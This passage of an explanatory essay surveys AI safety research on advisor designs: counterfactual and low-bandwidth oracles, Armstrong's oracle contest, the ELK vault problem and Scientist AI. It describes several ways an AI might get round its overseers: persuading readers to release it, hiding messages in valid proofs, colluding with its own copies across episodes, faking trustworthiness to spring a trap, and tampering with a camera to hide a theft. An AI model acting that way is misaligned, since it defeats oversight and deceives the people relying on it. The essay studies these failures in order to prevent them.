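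In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) trace the problem to the structure of the task. Their diagrams use arrows for causes and special nodes for the system's decision and its reward. After removing arrows from observations that cannot help the decision, they prove that a system can have an incentive to control something only if a chain of arrows leads from that thing to the reward. For a question-answering system, an arrow runs from the answer to the state of the world, because people read the answer. Another runs from the state of the world to the reward, because that state determines whether the answer was right. The advisor can therefore influence the world through its answers and has an incentive to do so.

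### Scoring only the replies that nobody reads

Removing either arrow would be enough. If people never read the replies, the advisor has no influence, but it is also useless. If it never gets a reward, it has no reason to answer well. The counterfactual oracle of Armstrong and O'Rourke removes one arrow or the other at random:

1. The askers choose a quantity, such as next year's profit, and set up an automatic way to measure it.
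2. The advisor gives its reply.
3. A random draw decides whether to erase the reply, with a chance of, say, 1 in 100.
4. If the draw says erase, nobody ever reads the reply. The automatic system waits for the outcome and rewards the advisor under a proper scoring rule.
5. Otherwise the advisor receives zero reward and shuts down, and only then do people read the reply.

Suppose the reward for a forecast is 100 minus its squared error, and a reply that is not a forecast gets nothing. For the company whose profit would be 6 without a forecast, the rewards are:

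| Reply | Reward if erased (1%) | Reward if read (99%) | Expected reward | Reward if people always read and score the reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6" | 100 | 0 | 1.00 | 96.76 |
| "10.5" | 79.75 | 0 | 0.80 | 100 |
| A message that persuades readers to release the advisor | 0 | 0 | 0 | The largest possible, by assumption |

Under ordinary scoring, the advisor would send the dangerous message or, if it had none, announce 10.5. Under the counterfactual design, its best reply is 6. In general, its best reply under this design is the expected value of the quantity given that nobody reads the reply. The erasure probability multiplies every expected reward equally, so it does not change which reply is best, though it does affect how many answers people lose and how many scored examples the advisor has to learn from.

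The method also works for some which-questions. The pharmacologist could ask which of her compounds will do best in a trial, and with what probability. When the draw erases the advisor's reply, she could reward the advisor with 2p − p² if the compound it names does best and −p² if it does not, where p is the probability it states. If the advisor states the true probability, it earns p² on average. If compound A has a 50% chance of doing best and compound B has a 30% chance, naming A earns 0.25 on average and naming B only 0.09. The advisor therefore does best by naming the likeliest compound and giving its true probability.

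Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, which reacted to forecasts in the way described above. The network learned only from the erased forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error on the forecasts that people read did not fall to zero, because it was still predicting what each profit would have been if nobody had read the forecast. The design is supposed to work this way, but the asker has to interpret the reply carefully. "6" is a direct answer to "What would the profit be if nobody read this forecast?", but it is false as an answer to "What will the profit be?"

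For the pharmacologist the two questions usually have the same answer, since an advisor's recommendation does not make a compound more effective. But she has to be ready to run the trial whenever the draw erases the reply. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a treatment will work gives useful information only if someone would test the treatment after an erasure. Without that test, the advisor has no incentive to predict correctly whether the treatment works.

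She also cannot put the same question to a second advisor after losing the first reply. The first advisor might expect this and predict a world in which people had read the second advisor's answer. The same problem arises if two hospitals each run a counterfactual oracle and make separate draws. If each reply has a 1 in 100 chance of being erased, both are erased only once in 10,000 times, so either advisor is almost always rewarded in a world that the other has influenced. To avoid this, the hospitals would have to share a single draw.

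### Choosing from a short list

The low-bandwidth oracle must choose its reply from a list that people have drawn up. People always read the reply, but a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits of information. If the pharmacologist allows "A", "B", "C" and "none of them", the reply carries at most two bits. A choice among a thousand companies carries just under ten, which is too few for a long, persuasive speech. The limit helps only if every item on the list is safe to read.

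Armstrong and O'Rourke observe that the list of answers and the reward together specify the question. In terms of the logic of questions, the list fixes the direct answers, and the reward determines which of them counts as true. This can remove an ambiguity in the wording. "Is A or B the stronger drug?" has two readings, but only one applies if the advisor's reward depends on which drug works at a lower dose. The pharmacologist must still include "none of them" on her list.

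Because people read the reply before they score it, self-confirming answers are possible again. Suppose share A would rise by 5% and share B by 4% if the advisor said nothing, and the advisor's reward depends on whether the share it names rises most. If naming a share adds half a percentage point to its rise, the advisor earns the full reward only by naming A. If naming a share adds two points, naming B also earns the full reward, because B then rises by 6% and A by 5%. Armstrong and O'Rourke call the question in the first case top answer preserving, meaning that the best answer is the same as if the advisor had stayed silent. They consider the worst questions to be those where the advisor can make an unlikely possibility likely just by naming it.

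Requiring an answer to be correct does not limit how much information it can carry either. In 2019 someone suggested to Armstrong that an advisor might safely supply mathematical proofs for a computer to check. He replied that he could easily hide messages in valid proofs by adding unnecessary lemmas and steps. Others proposed accepting only the shortest proof, which would leave the advisor less choice about what to write.

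### Separate episodes

In both designs, each run of the advisor is a separate episode. The advisor must receive its whole reward before the episode ends, and must not care about anything that happens afterwards. If it cared about later rewards, it might use one reply to make later questions easier. A counterfactual oracle can answer several questions in one episode if a single draw covers all of them and their scores are added together. But a low-bandwidth oracle whose reward depended on several questions could give replies that are dangerous in combination even if each is harmless alone, since ten yes-or-no replies carry as much information as one choice among 1,024 options.

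Using several advisors does not get around this. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers and a safety limit of five bits per reply. The askers might get the first five bits from one advisor and the last five from another. This is safe if they can check and reward the first half before starting the second advisor. If they need the second half to check the first, the two advisors can each supply half of a dangerous message. The best questions for a low-bandwidth oracle are therefore those that people can break into small parts and check part by part.

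### The contest for good questions

In *Contest*, a 2019 online post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to put to either type of oracle, with $350 for the best question for each design and $300 for interesting ideas that did not quite work. The post's comment thread became a test of the approach. Entrants had to say which design their question was for. After seeing some early entries, Armstrong also required them to specify how long the episode would last and how the outcome would be calculated by the end of it.

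His own example was a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. She needs something to compare the recommended team with, so she cannot simply fund that team and reward the advisor if the team does well. With a low-bandwidth oracle, she can fund the recommended team and another picked at random, and after a year reward the advisor if she judges that its team did better. With a counterfactual oracle, she commits to funding two random teams if the draw erases the reply, then asks which team would most consistently outperform the others. Either way, she only has to recognise good research afterwards and doesn't have to define it beforehand.

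According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), the best ideas for the counterfactual oracle used it to find out what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves. One entry by Wei Dai, who won the prize for the counterfactual oracle, asked the oracle to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. If the draw erased the reply, a program would compare the predicted posts with those that readers rated highest.

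This avoids several of the defects that make questions ill-posed. The forum will almost certainly publish some posts, so the question has an answer, and nobody has to define a good idea. The answer also comes in concepts that people already use or could have worked out, so ontology mismatch is less of a problem. But the advisor tells people only what they would have found out anyway, though much sooner. Someone in the thread made this point about asking for an essay and scoring it by its similarity to an expert's, which "only gives you human levels of performance". If the advisor understands the pharmacologist's disease better than anyone, asking what her colleagues would write next year makes little use of that understanding.

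Wei Dai also shared the low-bandwidth prize, for proposing that the advisor point to where evidence of a serious crime could be found. The other winner, William_S, suggested listing possible lines of criticism of a plan for safe AI and having the advisor pick one. The researchers would pick another at random, spend equal time on both, and reward the advisor if its choice proved more useful.

The most serious flaw anyone found was in the forum idea and others like it. The advisor predicts posts from a world in which nobody read its reply, and if that world contains a hostile AI, the AI could write posts to manipulate the people who see the prediction. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum instead. But a commenter called cousin_it, who won $150, showed that the danger could also come from much further in the future. If people in the erased world are consulting an advisor of their own,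 its reply may contain a message from later still, and a chain of overlapping predictions could carry that message back over decades. He accepted a partial remedy, which is to stop using advisors for the length of the prediction period whenever an erasure occurs. That breaks the chain but does not help if the hostile AI appears within a single prediction period.

### Getting the question right the first time

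Armstrong admitted in *Contest* that neither design allows "long discussions to clarify terms", so an asker has to find the defects in her question before she asks it. His rules help, because writing down the possible answers, a date and a method of scoring removes much of the vagueness. One entrant who wanted to ask "What is good?" was told that he would already have to define good to tell the advisor how well it had done.

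The rules are less effective at catching false presuppositions. Suppose the pharmacologist asks a counterfactual oracle what percentage of patients will recover in next year's trial of A, and the trial might be cancelled. If the automatic system gives no reward when there is no trial, the advisor does best by predicting the recovery rate assuming the trial takes place. It will reply "60%" whether the chance of a trial is 99% or 1%. Kaplan found the same fault in database systems, although the advisor here has no motive to mislead anyone. If the pharmacologist realizes that the trial might be cancelled, she can correct the fault by also asking, in the same episode, how likely the trial is and adding the two scores together.

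Large disasters produce the same gap. Wei Dai proposed using predicted newspaper articles as a warning system. He noted that the advisor would not predict any disaster bad enough to destroy it or the system that rewards it, so the absence of a warning might give people a false sense of security.

One contributor to the thread proposed asking the advisor whether a question is malformed and, if so, how to rephrase it. This would again let the advisor correct the question, which is what the phlogiston chemist needed. Such an answer is harder to score, because someone would have to judge whether the new question was better, and the chemist could not do that until he understood oxygen.

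Even a well-posed question may not cover what the asker wants to know. A former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, recalled a question about whether two countries would sign a peace treaty. Most forecasters thought a signing unlikely because they did not expect lasting peace. The countries signed a treaty, and it broke down two days later. The askers would have learned little about peace from the best-scoring forecast. If the question is vaguer, such as whether the asker will later consider a country "safe", the advisor has to predict the asker's opinion instead.

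Other questions are clear but impossible to score in time. One entrant wanted to ask why we see no signs of alien civilisations and offered a short list of explanations to choose from. The list would give the question a fixed set of direct answers, but nobody could determine the right one before the episode ended.

Armstrong's general reply is to let people judge the outcome by whatever standard they come to hold. In one of his sample entries, he asks which of his friends will surprise him most over the next fortnight, partly to learn what he means by "surprise". The advisor has little influence over that meaning, because its choice among so few friends conveys only about three bits. But another entrant, who proposed having researchers rate how much insight the advisor's choice had given them, warned that this would favour apparent insight over real insight. Armstrong agreed that the problem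 would remain until someone could measure real insight.

Judges may also be swayed by knowing which option the advisor preferred. To prevent this, one entry proposed having the advisor rank a million experiments in secret. A program would pick three at random, people would carry them out, and expert judges would rate the results before seeing the ranking. This would make the ratings more independent, but it would not help the judges recognise a result whose importance they cannot yet understand.

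### From incentives to trained systems

Both designs rest on the argument that the advisor will not manipulate people because it gains nothing by doing so. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, objected in the contest thread that this does not follow for a trained system. Developers need reason to believe that training will produce a system that does not manipulate people, and they cannot assume it will produce one that wants exactly the reward they had in mind.

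The objection came up over a proposal by another entrant, evhub, to combine a counterfactual oracle with amplification, in which a person answers a hard question by consulting the advisor on simpler ones. Evhub conceded that most goal-seeking systems trained this way would care about more than the erased cases. A system that cares only about its own reward could behave almost identically in training to one that cares as much about its copies' rewards as its own. The second system might cooperate with its copies across episodes, which separate episodes are meant to prevent.

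Everitt and colleagues acknowledge similar limits to their diagrams. They assume that the system is perfectly rational, which is almost never realistic, and that it reasons about what its decisions cause. A system that reasoned differently might treat its own choice as evidence of what its copies will choose, and the diagram has no arrow for that link. They defend the rationality assumption by arguing that it shows what increasingly intelligent systems would tend towards. This seems a fair defence of studying incentives, since a design that rewards manipulation is hard to recommend however the system is trained. But the defence does not establish that a trained advisor would be safe, and later designs such as Scientist AI try to address motives through training.

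Christiano also doubted that erasure was necessary. Developers usually collect data first and then look for the system that would have predicted it best, so they are not selecting systems for their success in changing the world. Repeating this process can still lead to self-confirming forecasts, because earlier versions of the advisor will have influenced the later data. He did not see why that was bad in itself, but the examples of the company and the donor suggest one reason. The forecast people end up with may have little to do with what would otherwise have happened.

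### Testing advice from an unknown advisor

Nobody can safely test these ideas on a hostile advisor of vastly superhuman intelligence. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes using chess, where machines already far outplay people. Before each move, a player receives advice from a stronger program designed to make the player either win or lose. The player knows the probability of each type of program but not which one is advising. The player commits to a move before seeing the advice, and can then only keep that move or switch to one the advisor suggests, so that the experiment shows whether the advice makes a difference.

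The proposed series of experiments could measure the probability of friendliness below which players do best by ignoring the advisor. A threshold of 40% would be worse news than one of 20%. The experimenters could also vary the length of messages and whether the player may ask questions, to test whether low bandwidth and the lack of discussion help or hurt. Miller and colleagues warn that the results would not carry over to an advisor that could manipulate people into acting against their own obvious interests.

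Whether to follow advice depends on the stakes as well as the advisor's honesty. Suppose a prize lies behind one of ten doors and the player may open only one. A friendly advisor will name the right door and a hostile one will name a wrong door. Even if the advisor is 80% likely to be hostile, the player should follow the advice, because doing so wins 20% of the time and guessing wins only 10%.

In another game the player opens two doors in turn, with advice before each. One door hides a great prize, one hides a small prize, and the others hide nothing. If the advisor is likely enough to be friendly, the player can find out whether it is friendly or hostile, because a friendly advisor points to the great prize first and a hostile one would never give that prize away just to gain trust. Miller and colleagues then put a trap behind one door. It goes off only if the player opens that door second,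 and it does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile advisor would now give up the great prize to have the player trust its second suggestion, so it would copy anything a friendly advisor might do to earn that trust.

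## The case for an advisor that reports what it believes

Oracle designs try to make even a hostile advisor harmless. Two other programmes try to train an advisor to state what it has worked out. The pharmacologist could then ask whether A cures the disease and benefit from the advisor's model of it, even if she cannot follow that model. The advisor might still be mistaken, but its answer would be its real view.

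The first programme comes from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask how to learn what an AI system has worked out but does not show in its output. This problem is usually called ELK, after the title. A group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed the second programme, Scientist AI, in 2025.

### The vault and its reporter

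Christiano and colleagues imagine a SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with a camera and many moving parts. Its owner cannot work out how to operate all the parts, so an AI system operates them for her. The system's core is a predictor that forecasts what the camera will show next, given what it has shown so far and a possible sequence of actions. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

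Some sequences produce a good video even though the diamond is gone, for example by leaving a fake on the pedestal or a picture in front of the lens. The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on that because a more capable system might get around those too. They also think it is dangerous to run a system that is searching for ways to fool its owner.

The predictor has to account for the theft to forecast the video correctly. If a robber puts up a screen that later rips, the predictor can predict the rip only if its calculations include the screen. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose adding a reporter, a part of the system that reads those calculations and answers questions in ordinary language. The owner would ask, "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer was no, she could reject the plan without understanding how the theft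 would work.

### Two reporters with the same score

People would mislabel the cases that matter most, so they can't train the reporter directly on those. They could instead train it on cases they can judge and hope that it also answers the harder ones honestly. For example, a weak AI could operate the vault, so that any tampering would be clumsy enough to see.

Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training might produce. A direct translator converts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the points where the diamond is and checks whether they are inside the vault. A human simulator looks only at the actions and the video, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude. The two might answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" as follows:

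| Case | What happens | What the camera shows | People's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | Nobody enters | The diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training 2 | A robber carries the diamond out in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| Training 3 | A robber takes the diamond and hangs a crooked photograph of it in front of the lens | The diamond, with the edge of a photograph | No | No | No |
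| After training | The diamond goes, and a perfect recording replaces the camera's signal | The diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes (wrong) |

The reporters agree in all three training cases, so their training scores cannot show which one the owner has. If people mislabel three of 1,000 cases, a simulator that copies the mistakes even outscores a perfect translator, by 1,000 to 997. In the last case, the human simulator approves the theft, and the system again has a reason to prefer plans that tamper with the camera.

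The pharmacologist would face the same problem with an advisor trained on compounds her colleagues already understand. A human simulator would tell her what a competent pharmacologist would conclude from the data she can see. Its answers would be right for the familiar compounds but could be wrong for the ones she needs help with. Unlike an approval-seeking advisor, it could learn to answer this way from correct labels, without trying to please her.

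### Attempts to tell them apart

Christiano and colleagues look for a better method by playing a game in which a builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a situation in which the reporter would give plainly false answers. A single possible situation, even an unlikely one, is enough to defeat the proposal. They set this standard because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could stop working with little warning soon after AI overtakes people.

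In most of Christiano and colleagues' test cases, the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. Christiano and colleagues do not expect real systems to be this simple, but they think a method that works on real systems should also work in this simple case.

One group of proposals improves the labels. The person who operates the vault could plan a trick and label the result herself. For example, she might exploit one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, and an observer who thinks of only three others would see nothing wrong. A reporter that simulated this observer would be penalized for its wrong answer, but one that simulated a more thorough observer, who checked all hundred weaknesses, would not.

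The builder can then give people AI assistants to help them understand the world, but the reporter can learn to simulate the assisted people. This would be harmless if the assistants could teach people everything the predictor knows. Christiano and colleagues doubt that they could do so with anything close to the compute needed to train the predictor. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may take much less compute to train than one that can explain why they fold that way.

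Other proposals penalise reporters for how they work rather than for what they answer. One such penalty, on complexity, may favour a translator when the predictor is small but a human simulator when the predictor is large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, which stays the same size whatever the predictor. The translator needs only something like a dictionary, but that dictionary may grow with the predictor until it is more complex than the simulator's model.

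A penalty on computing time looks more promising, because the translator can reuse work that the predictor has already done. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that a cleverly chosen set of training questions would make the penalty work.

Another proposal was to reward reporters that answer from the early stages of the predictor's calculations. A translator can say that the diamond is gone once the predictor has worked out that the robber takes it, while a simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the video will show the theft. The breaker's counterexample is a robber who disables the camera before stealing the diamond. The predictor can then work out what people will believe before it works out that the diamond is stolen. A reporter that answers as soon as it can determine either the truth or what people will believe would say that the diamond is safe.

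In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center invited outsiders to play the builder, with prizes of up to $50,000. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most of the submissions explored approaches it had already considered. The counterexamples show that each method could fail, but not how often training actually produces a human simulator. There are now both theorems and experiments on that question.

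### Which questions the method has to answer

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* limits its goal to honest answers to "straightforward" questions, whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model. In the formal version of the training procedure, the person must pose a question that she thinks can be answered unambiguously.

Under the same limits, the breaker can count a false answer against a method only if the model understood the question, the answer is unambiguously wrong, and the model knew it was wrong. The model counts as understanding the question if it can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what their terms mean. If the pharmacologist asks whether A or B is the stronger drug and the model answers "A" when B has the larger maximum effect, the method has not failed, because "stronger" could have meant that A works at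 a lower dose.

Christiano and colleagues call this narrow elicitation. It covers only questions that already mean something to the person asking, and it does not require the AI to teach her new concepts. The AI may say nothing about important events that she cannot ask about. Narrow elicitation therefore does not help the eighteenth-century chemist improve his question about phlogiston, because he first needs to hear about oxygen.

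The condition in the training procedure is about what the asker thinks, and she can be wrong. The chemist would have said his question was perfectly clear, and so would the pharmacologist who asks which compounds failed a trial that never took place.

This could affect what the reporter learns. Christiano and colleagues suggest penalising an answer only if the person judging it finds it unambiguously worse than some alternative. If the judge was unsure whether there had been a trial, "There was no trial" would escape a penalty. If she was confident that there had been one, she would mark the correction as worse than "only C failed", and the reporter would learn not to make it. As a partial remedy, they propose training an AI critic to point out how the judge might be mistaken, so that she withholds judgement more often.

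### When the concepts do not match

An advisor may also model the world in terms that have no simple counterpart in the question. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between the AI's model of the world and a human's. People think about solid objects, for example, while an AI might think only about atoms or fields. It might also forecast politics from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person believes. Christiano and colleagues worry most about messier mismatches, in which the AI thinks in terms that a person wouldn't recognise as concepts.

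They assume that a correct translation exists even then, because both models describe the same world. The hard part is getting training to find it. In the comments on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, one contributor suggested avoiding the mismatch by rewarding the AI for using concepts that people can understand. The reply was that such an AI might predict less well and lose out to a competitor without that restriction. The approach could still work if the loss in accuracy was small and developers agreed to accept it, but the Alignment Research Center wanted a method that did not depend on such an agreement.

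The appendix to the 2021 paper works through several questions whose concepts do not fit the AI's model. In one, the AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, so nothing in its model stays the same from one minute to the next. A person asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The AI should still answer yes if nobody has touched the chair. In the person's model, what she sees at 7:06 looks just like what she saw at 7:05 because it is the same chair.

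If someone swapped the chair for a lookalike in between, "yes" would be wrong, since the chair would look the same only because someone chose a good match. The case is harder if someone replaces the chair a tiny piece at a time during that minute. Philosophers have long argued about whether a ship rebuilt this way is still the same ship, and Christiano and colleagues do not want the AI to settle the matter. They point out that saying the chair has simply been standing there would still be plainly false.

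Their solution amounts to changing the question. "Is it the same chair?" has no definite set of direct answers here, because people have never decided what "same" means in such a case. They can ask instead, "Does it look the same because nobody touched it, or because somebody picked matching parts?" This is a why-question with its contrast spelled out, as van Fraassen recommended, and it has a definite set of direct answers.

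Their other main example is an AI that knows viruses cause flu and answers questions from people who blame miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because something real causes the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a poisoner chose the victims from the guest list, it should say that miasma was not to blame, although the illness looks much the same. Narrow elicitation does not require the AI to explain germs. Christiano and colleagues grant that the boundaries are fuzzier here than in the chair example. They would not count a wrong answer about miasma against a method, because the concept is too crude to support unambiguous statements.

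"Miasma was present" is a more charitable answer than "phlogiston does not exist". It lets the hosts tell an infection from a poisoning, but it also confirms their theory, so they may burn incense when they should be keeping the sick apart. Similarly, an advisor might tell the chemist that a metal is rich in phlogiston, meaning that it combines readily with oxygen. He could use this to predict what will burn, but he would be wrong if he concluded that the metal would lose weight as it burned.

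### Whether plain questions are enough

Christiano and colleagues think that narrow questions may be all that safety requires. They most want to know whether people who look safe and well on camera really are, or whether the camera is showing actors, automata or a moving picture. Such questions have clear answers if the world is going well, because by the time it is unclear whether people are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. People could leave harder questions, such as what they ultimately want, to their wiser future selves.

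In their example, a person uses plain questions to judge only the next 24 hours. She asks whether she will have eaten and whether anyone will have harmed her, and uses the answers to choose which possible version of herself tomorrow she would trust to make the next choice. That version then chooses the same way, and so on through a long chain. The scheme assumes that an AI can keep people safe without great difficulty and that the future can wait while people think.

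It also has a gap, which its inventors point out. A brilliant marketer might show someone a ten-second advertisement that leads him, five years later, to devote himself to making paperclips. No plain question about his day would reveal the manipulation. Christiano and colleagues' current best guess is that comparing many futures that look equally good to him beforehand could reveal it, since in nearly all of them he does not care about paperclips.

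A more basic objection is that a question that seems clear to the person asking it can have no settled answer in some states of the world. One of their own examples is an AI that builds a strawberry from scratch. Whether the result is "really" a strawberry depends on which arrangements of atoms count as one, and nobody has decided that. They suggest asking instead whether it grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual.

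This works well for someone who wants an ordinary strawberry, but it is less useful to someone who wants a new thing. Suppose compound A stops the disease in the pharmacologist's patients by altering their cells so that the cells work like neither healthy nor diseased ones. "Is this patient cured?" had a clear answer for every patient she had seen before, but nothing in her use of the word "cured" determines whether it applies here. She would not learn this from a plain yes or no. A cautious reporter could say yes only when the answer is yes on every reasonable reading of the question, but she would then hear "no" about some patients who are doing well.

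Christiano and colleagues deliberately set such borderline cases aside because they have not yet found a method that avoids even the clear failures. That is a sensible research strategy, but borderline cases may be common for someone using an advisor to find new treatments.

Even when every question is clear, the asker has to think of the right one. *Is ELK enough?* describes plans whose flaws even a full solution to ELK does not seem to reveal, although in each example some further question would have revealed them. False presuppositions pose a similar problem, since the asker can guard only against the ones she has thought to doubt.

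It is also somewhat unclear what it means for a predictor to believe anything about the diamond. *ELK Thought Dump* argues that the obvious standard of truth for a system that only predicts its observations is whether those predictions are correct. That standard leaves out truth about the outside world. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge and rely on human judgement to decide when a model clearly knew better.

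### Facts and claims in Scientist AI

The 2021 programme starts with whatever predictor training produces and looks for a way to read it. The Scientist AI proposal is instead to build a predictor that works with statements in human language from the start. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed combining a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turned the idea into a formal argument about safety.

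The 2026 design accepts only statements that are either true or false. These include "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", even though nobody yet knows whether it is true. The design excludes "Hello!" and "Red is the best color", but either can become a valid statement with added context, such as who said it or whose preference it expresses.

Before training, the developers label every record as either a factual observation or a communication act. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a computation, or something proved. Almost everything else is a communication act, which records that a particular source said something at a particular time. For example, the record of a flat-earth website shows that the website made its claim, but not whether the claim is true.

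Suppose forty articles report that compound A cures the disease. A language model trained to imitate text would learn to repeat this. Scientist AI would instead receive forty records that an author wrote this, and would have to explain them. Its design requires it to consider any asserted claim as a possible explanation, so it would consider that A does cure the disease. It can also consider other explanations, such as that the manufacturer paid for the articles. If direct measurements from a trial showed no improvement, the second explanation would become more likely. The pharmacologist could then ask whether A cures the disease, instead of what people say about it.

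### Averaging over theories

The predictor's answer is a probability, written Q(y | x), that y is true given that x is. It approximates the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that follows from a set of starting weights and all of the data. In effect, the predictor averages over every theory that could explain the data:

Q(y | x) ≈ the sum, over all theories, of (probability of y given x on that theory) × (weight of that theory given the data and x)

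A theory has more weight if it fits the data well and is short. Suppose two theories fit equally well, but one gives A a 90% chance of curing and the other gives it no chance. If the second takes three more bits to write down, and each extra bit halves a theory's starting weight, the weights are 8/9 and 1/9, and the answer is 8/9 × 90% = 80%. A system that used only the theory with more weight would answer 90%, which overstates what the data support.

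The predictor can answer immediately, or it can first propose intermediate statements, much as a mathematician sketches a proof to see whether a conjecture is likely to hold. It assigns each statement a probability and uses them to reach its answer. The asker can also see these statements, so she has more to examine than the final number.

Bengio and colleagues call the predictor honest if its outputs depend only on the starting weights, the kind of model and the data, and never on the effects its answers will have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if it has poor data or too little computing power.

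A separate layer of ordinary program code decides whether to release an answer. It gets two probabilities from the predictor: that of some specified harm if the answer is released, and that of the same harm if it is withheld. If the risk rises from 1% to 5%, the odds of harm go from 1 to 99 to 1 to 19, an increase of about 5.2 times. When the increase is above a set threshold, the code returns a "no prediction" symbol instead of a probability. This protects people from dangerous answers, but it is not a corrective answer, because the pharmacologist could not tell from the symbol alone whether anything was wrong with her question, or what it was.

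### Training that ignores what answers bring about

The developers fix the training data in advance, and their choice of which version of the predictor to keep doesn't depend on anything that happens after people read an answer. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. If the developers later observe the effects of an answer, they may add those effects to the data for a future predictor, but only as ordinary observations.

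The counterfactual oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer, whereas Scientist AI can also forecast the effects of its own answers. In the earlier bankruptcy example, an advisor scored on its accuracy did better by announcing 20% than the self-confirming 40%. The Scientist AI predictor would estimate the chance of bankruptcy for each possible announcement, and the surrounding code would pick 40% using a rule that people can inspect. The code would need a rule for choosing among several self-confirming forecasts, and if there were none, as with the perverse donor, it could choose the forecast that came closest to being self-confirming.

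The formal safety argument concerns harms that take many coordinated errors to bring about. A predictor that happened to underestimate one risk would not be enough. It would have to do so repeatedly and in a consistent way. Bengio and colleagues argue that such predictors are very rare among all those with a similar training error, and that training has no reason to seek them out. They prove that:

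chance of getting a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of predictors that are dangerous at any level of training error, before training has favoured some predictors over others, and C is the most that training can multiply that share by. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The inequality itself assumes little, but the argument depends on R and C being small, and the reasons for thinking they are small are plausibility arguments rather than measurements.

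### What Scientist AI leaves unestablished

The most immediate gap is that nobody has supplied the algorithm that sorts records into facts and claims. Bengio and colleagues say what it must achieve but not how to build it. The line is not obvious even in their own examples, since they list "The Earth orbits the Sun" as a fact but treat published scientific theories as claims that the predictor need not accept.

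Filing a false claim as a fact during the sorting would be a serious mistake. The predictor treats every recorded fact as true, so an ideal Bayesian calculation could never reverse the error, no matter what other evidence came in. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and recommend data checks and greater caution where they are likely.

The predictor could also learn to treat "A cures" as "experts would say that A cures", which is what a human simulator would report. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn the literal meaning instead, because a single fact can explain many people's statements at once, but they describe this as a premise that experiments must test. They also concede that the predictor might hold beliefs it cannot put into words, so the design solves only part of the ELK problem. They argue that their safety result does not need a full solution.

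Developers also cannot simply convert an existing chatbot, because the design calls for a predictor that is not built from a language model trained on ordinary text. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues noted that researchers had tried the relevant methods only on short theories about particular domains. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), a statement from LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, presents the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not as an absolute guarantee. The case covers hidden goals in the predictor itself, but not misuse or a single honest mistake, such as wrongly telling the pharmacologist that A is safe.

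### Both programmes start from a well-posed question

Christiano and colleagues require a question that the asker believes to be unambiguous, and Scientist AI requires a statement that is definitely true or false. Neither programme includes a method for turning a muddled question into either of these.

Scientist AI's format removes some defects. The pharmacologist cannot ask which compound cures, so she has to submit "A cures", "B cures" and "C cures" separately. If their probabilities are 80%, 70% and 10%, the total exceeds 100%, and she can see that her assumption that only one compound works is doubtful. "X is the best policy" would not count as a valid statement until she named a standard for "best". She could also ask the different question of whether the minister thinks X is best.

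Other defects remain. If she asks for the probability that A passed, given that there was a trial last year, the answer will not reveal that the trial never took place. The counterfactual oracle had the same weakness. Very low probabilities for every amount of phlogiston above zero could mislead the chemist just as the answer "none" could.

Ambiguity is harder to spot. Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 that the system should also average over the plausible interpretations of an instruction. This makes sense for a safety check, which can block an action that is dangerous on any plausible reading, but it works less well for a question. Suppose the system is certain that drug A works at a lower dose and that drug B has a larger maximum effect, and it considers these two senses of "stronger" equally likely. It would answer 50% when asked whether A is stronger, and the pharmacologist would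 probably think it knew nothing about either drug.

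## The case for splitting a question into parts that people can check

A reporter or a Scientist AI would give the pharmacologist an answer she has to take largely on trust, because she cannot follow how the system reached it. Since 2018 Paul Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and others have worked on another approach, decomposition, which replaces a question with subquestions whose answers together settle it. They argue that a person who cannot judge an answer may still be able to judge each step that leads to it. "Does A cure the disease?" would become a few narrower questions, which would be split again until the pharmacologist could check the answers herself.

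This works only if the subquestions stay connected to the question at the top. The logic of questions has a test for that.

### When one question leads to another

Wiśniewski defines erotetic implication for an original question, a subquestion and a set of premises, which are the statements that the person splitting the question takes for granted. The original question implies the subquestion if two conditions hold:

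1. If the premises are true and the original question has a true direct answer, the subquestion has one too.
2. Each direct answer to the subquestion, together with the premises, guarantees that some smaller part of the original list of direct answers contains a true one.

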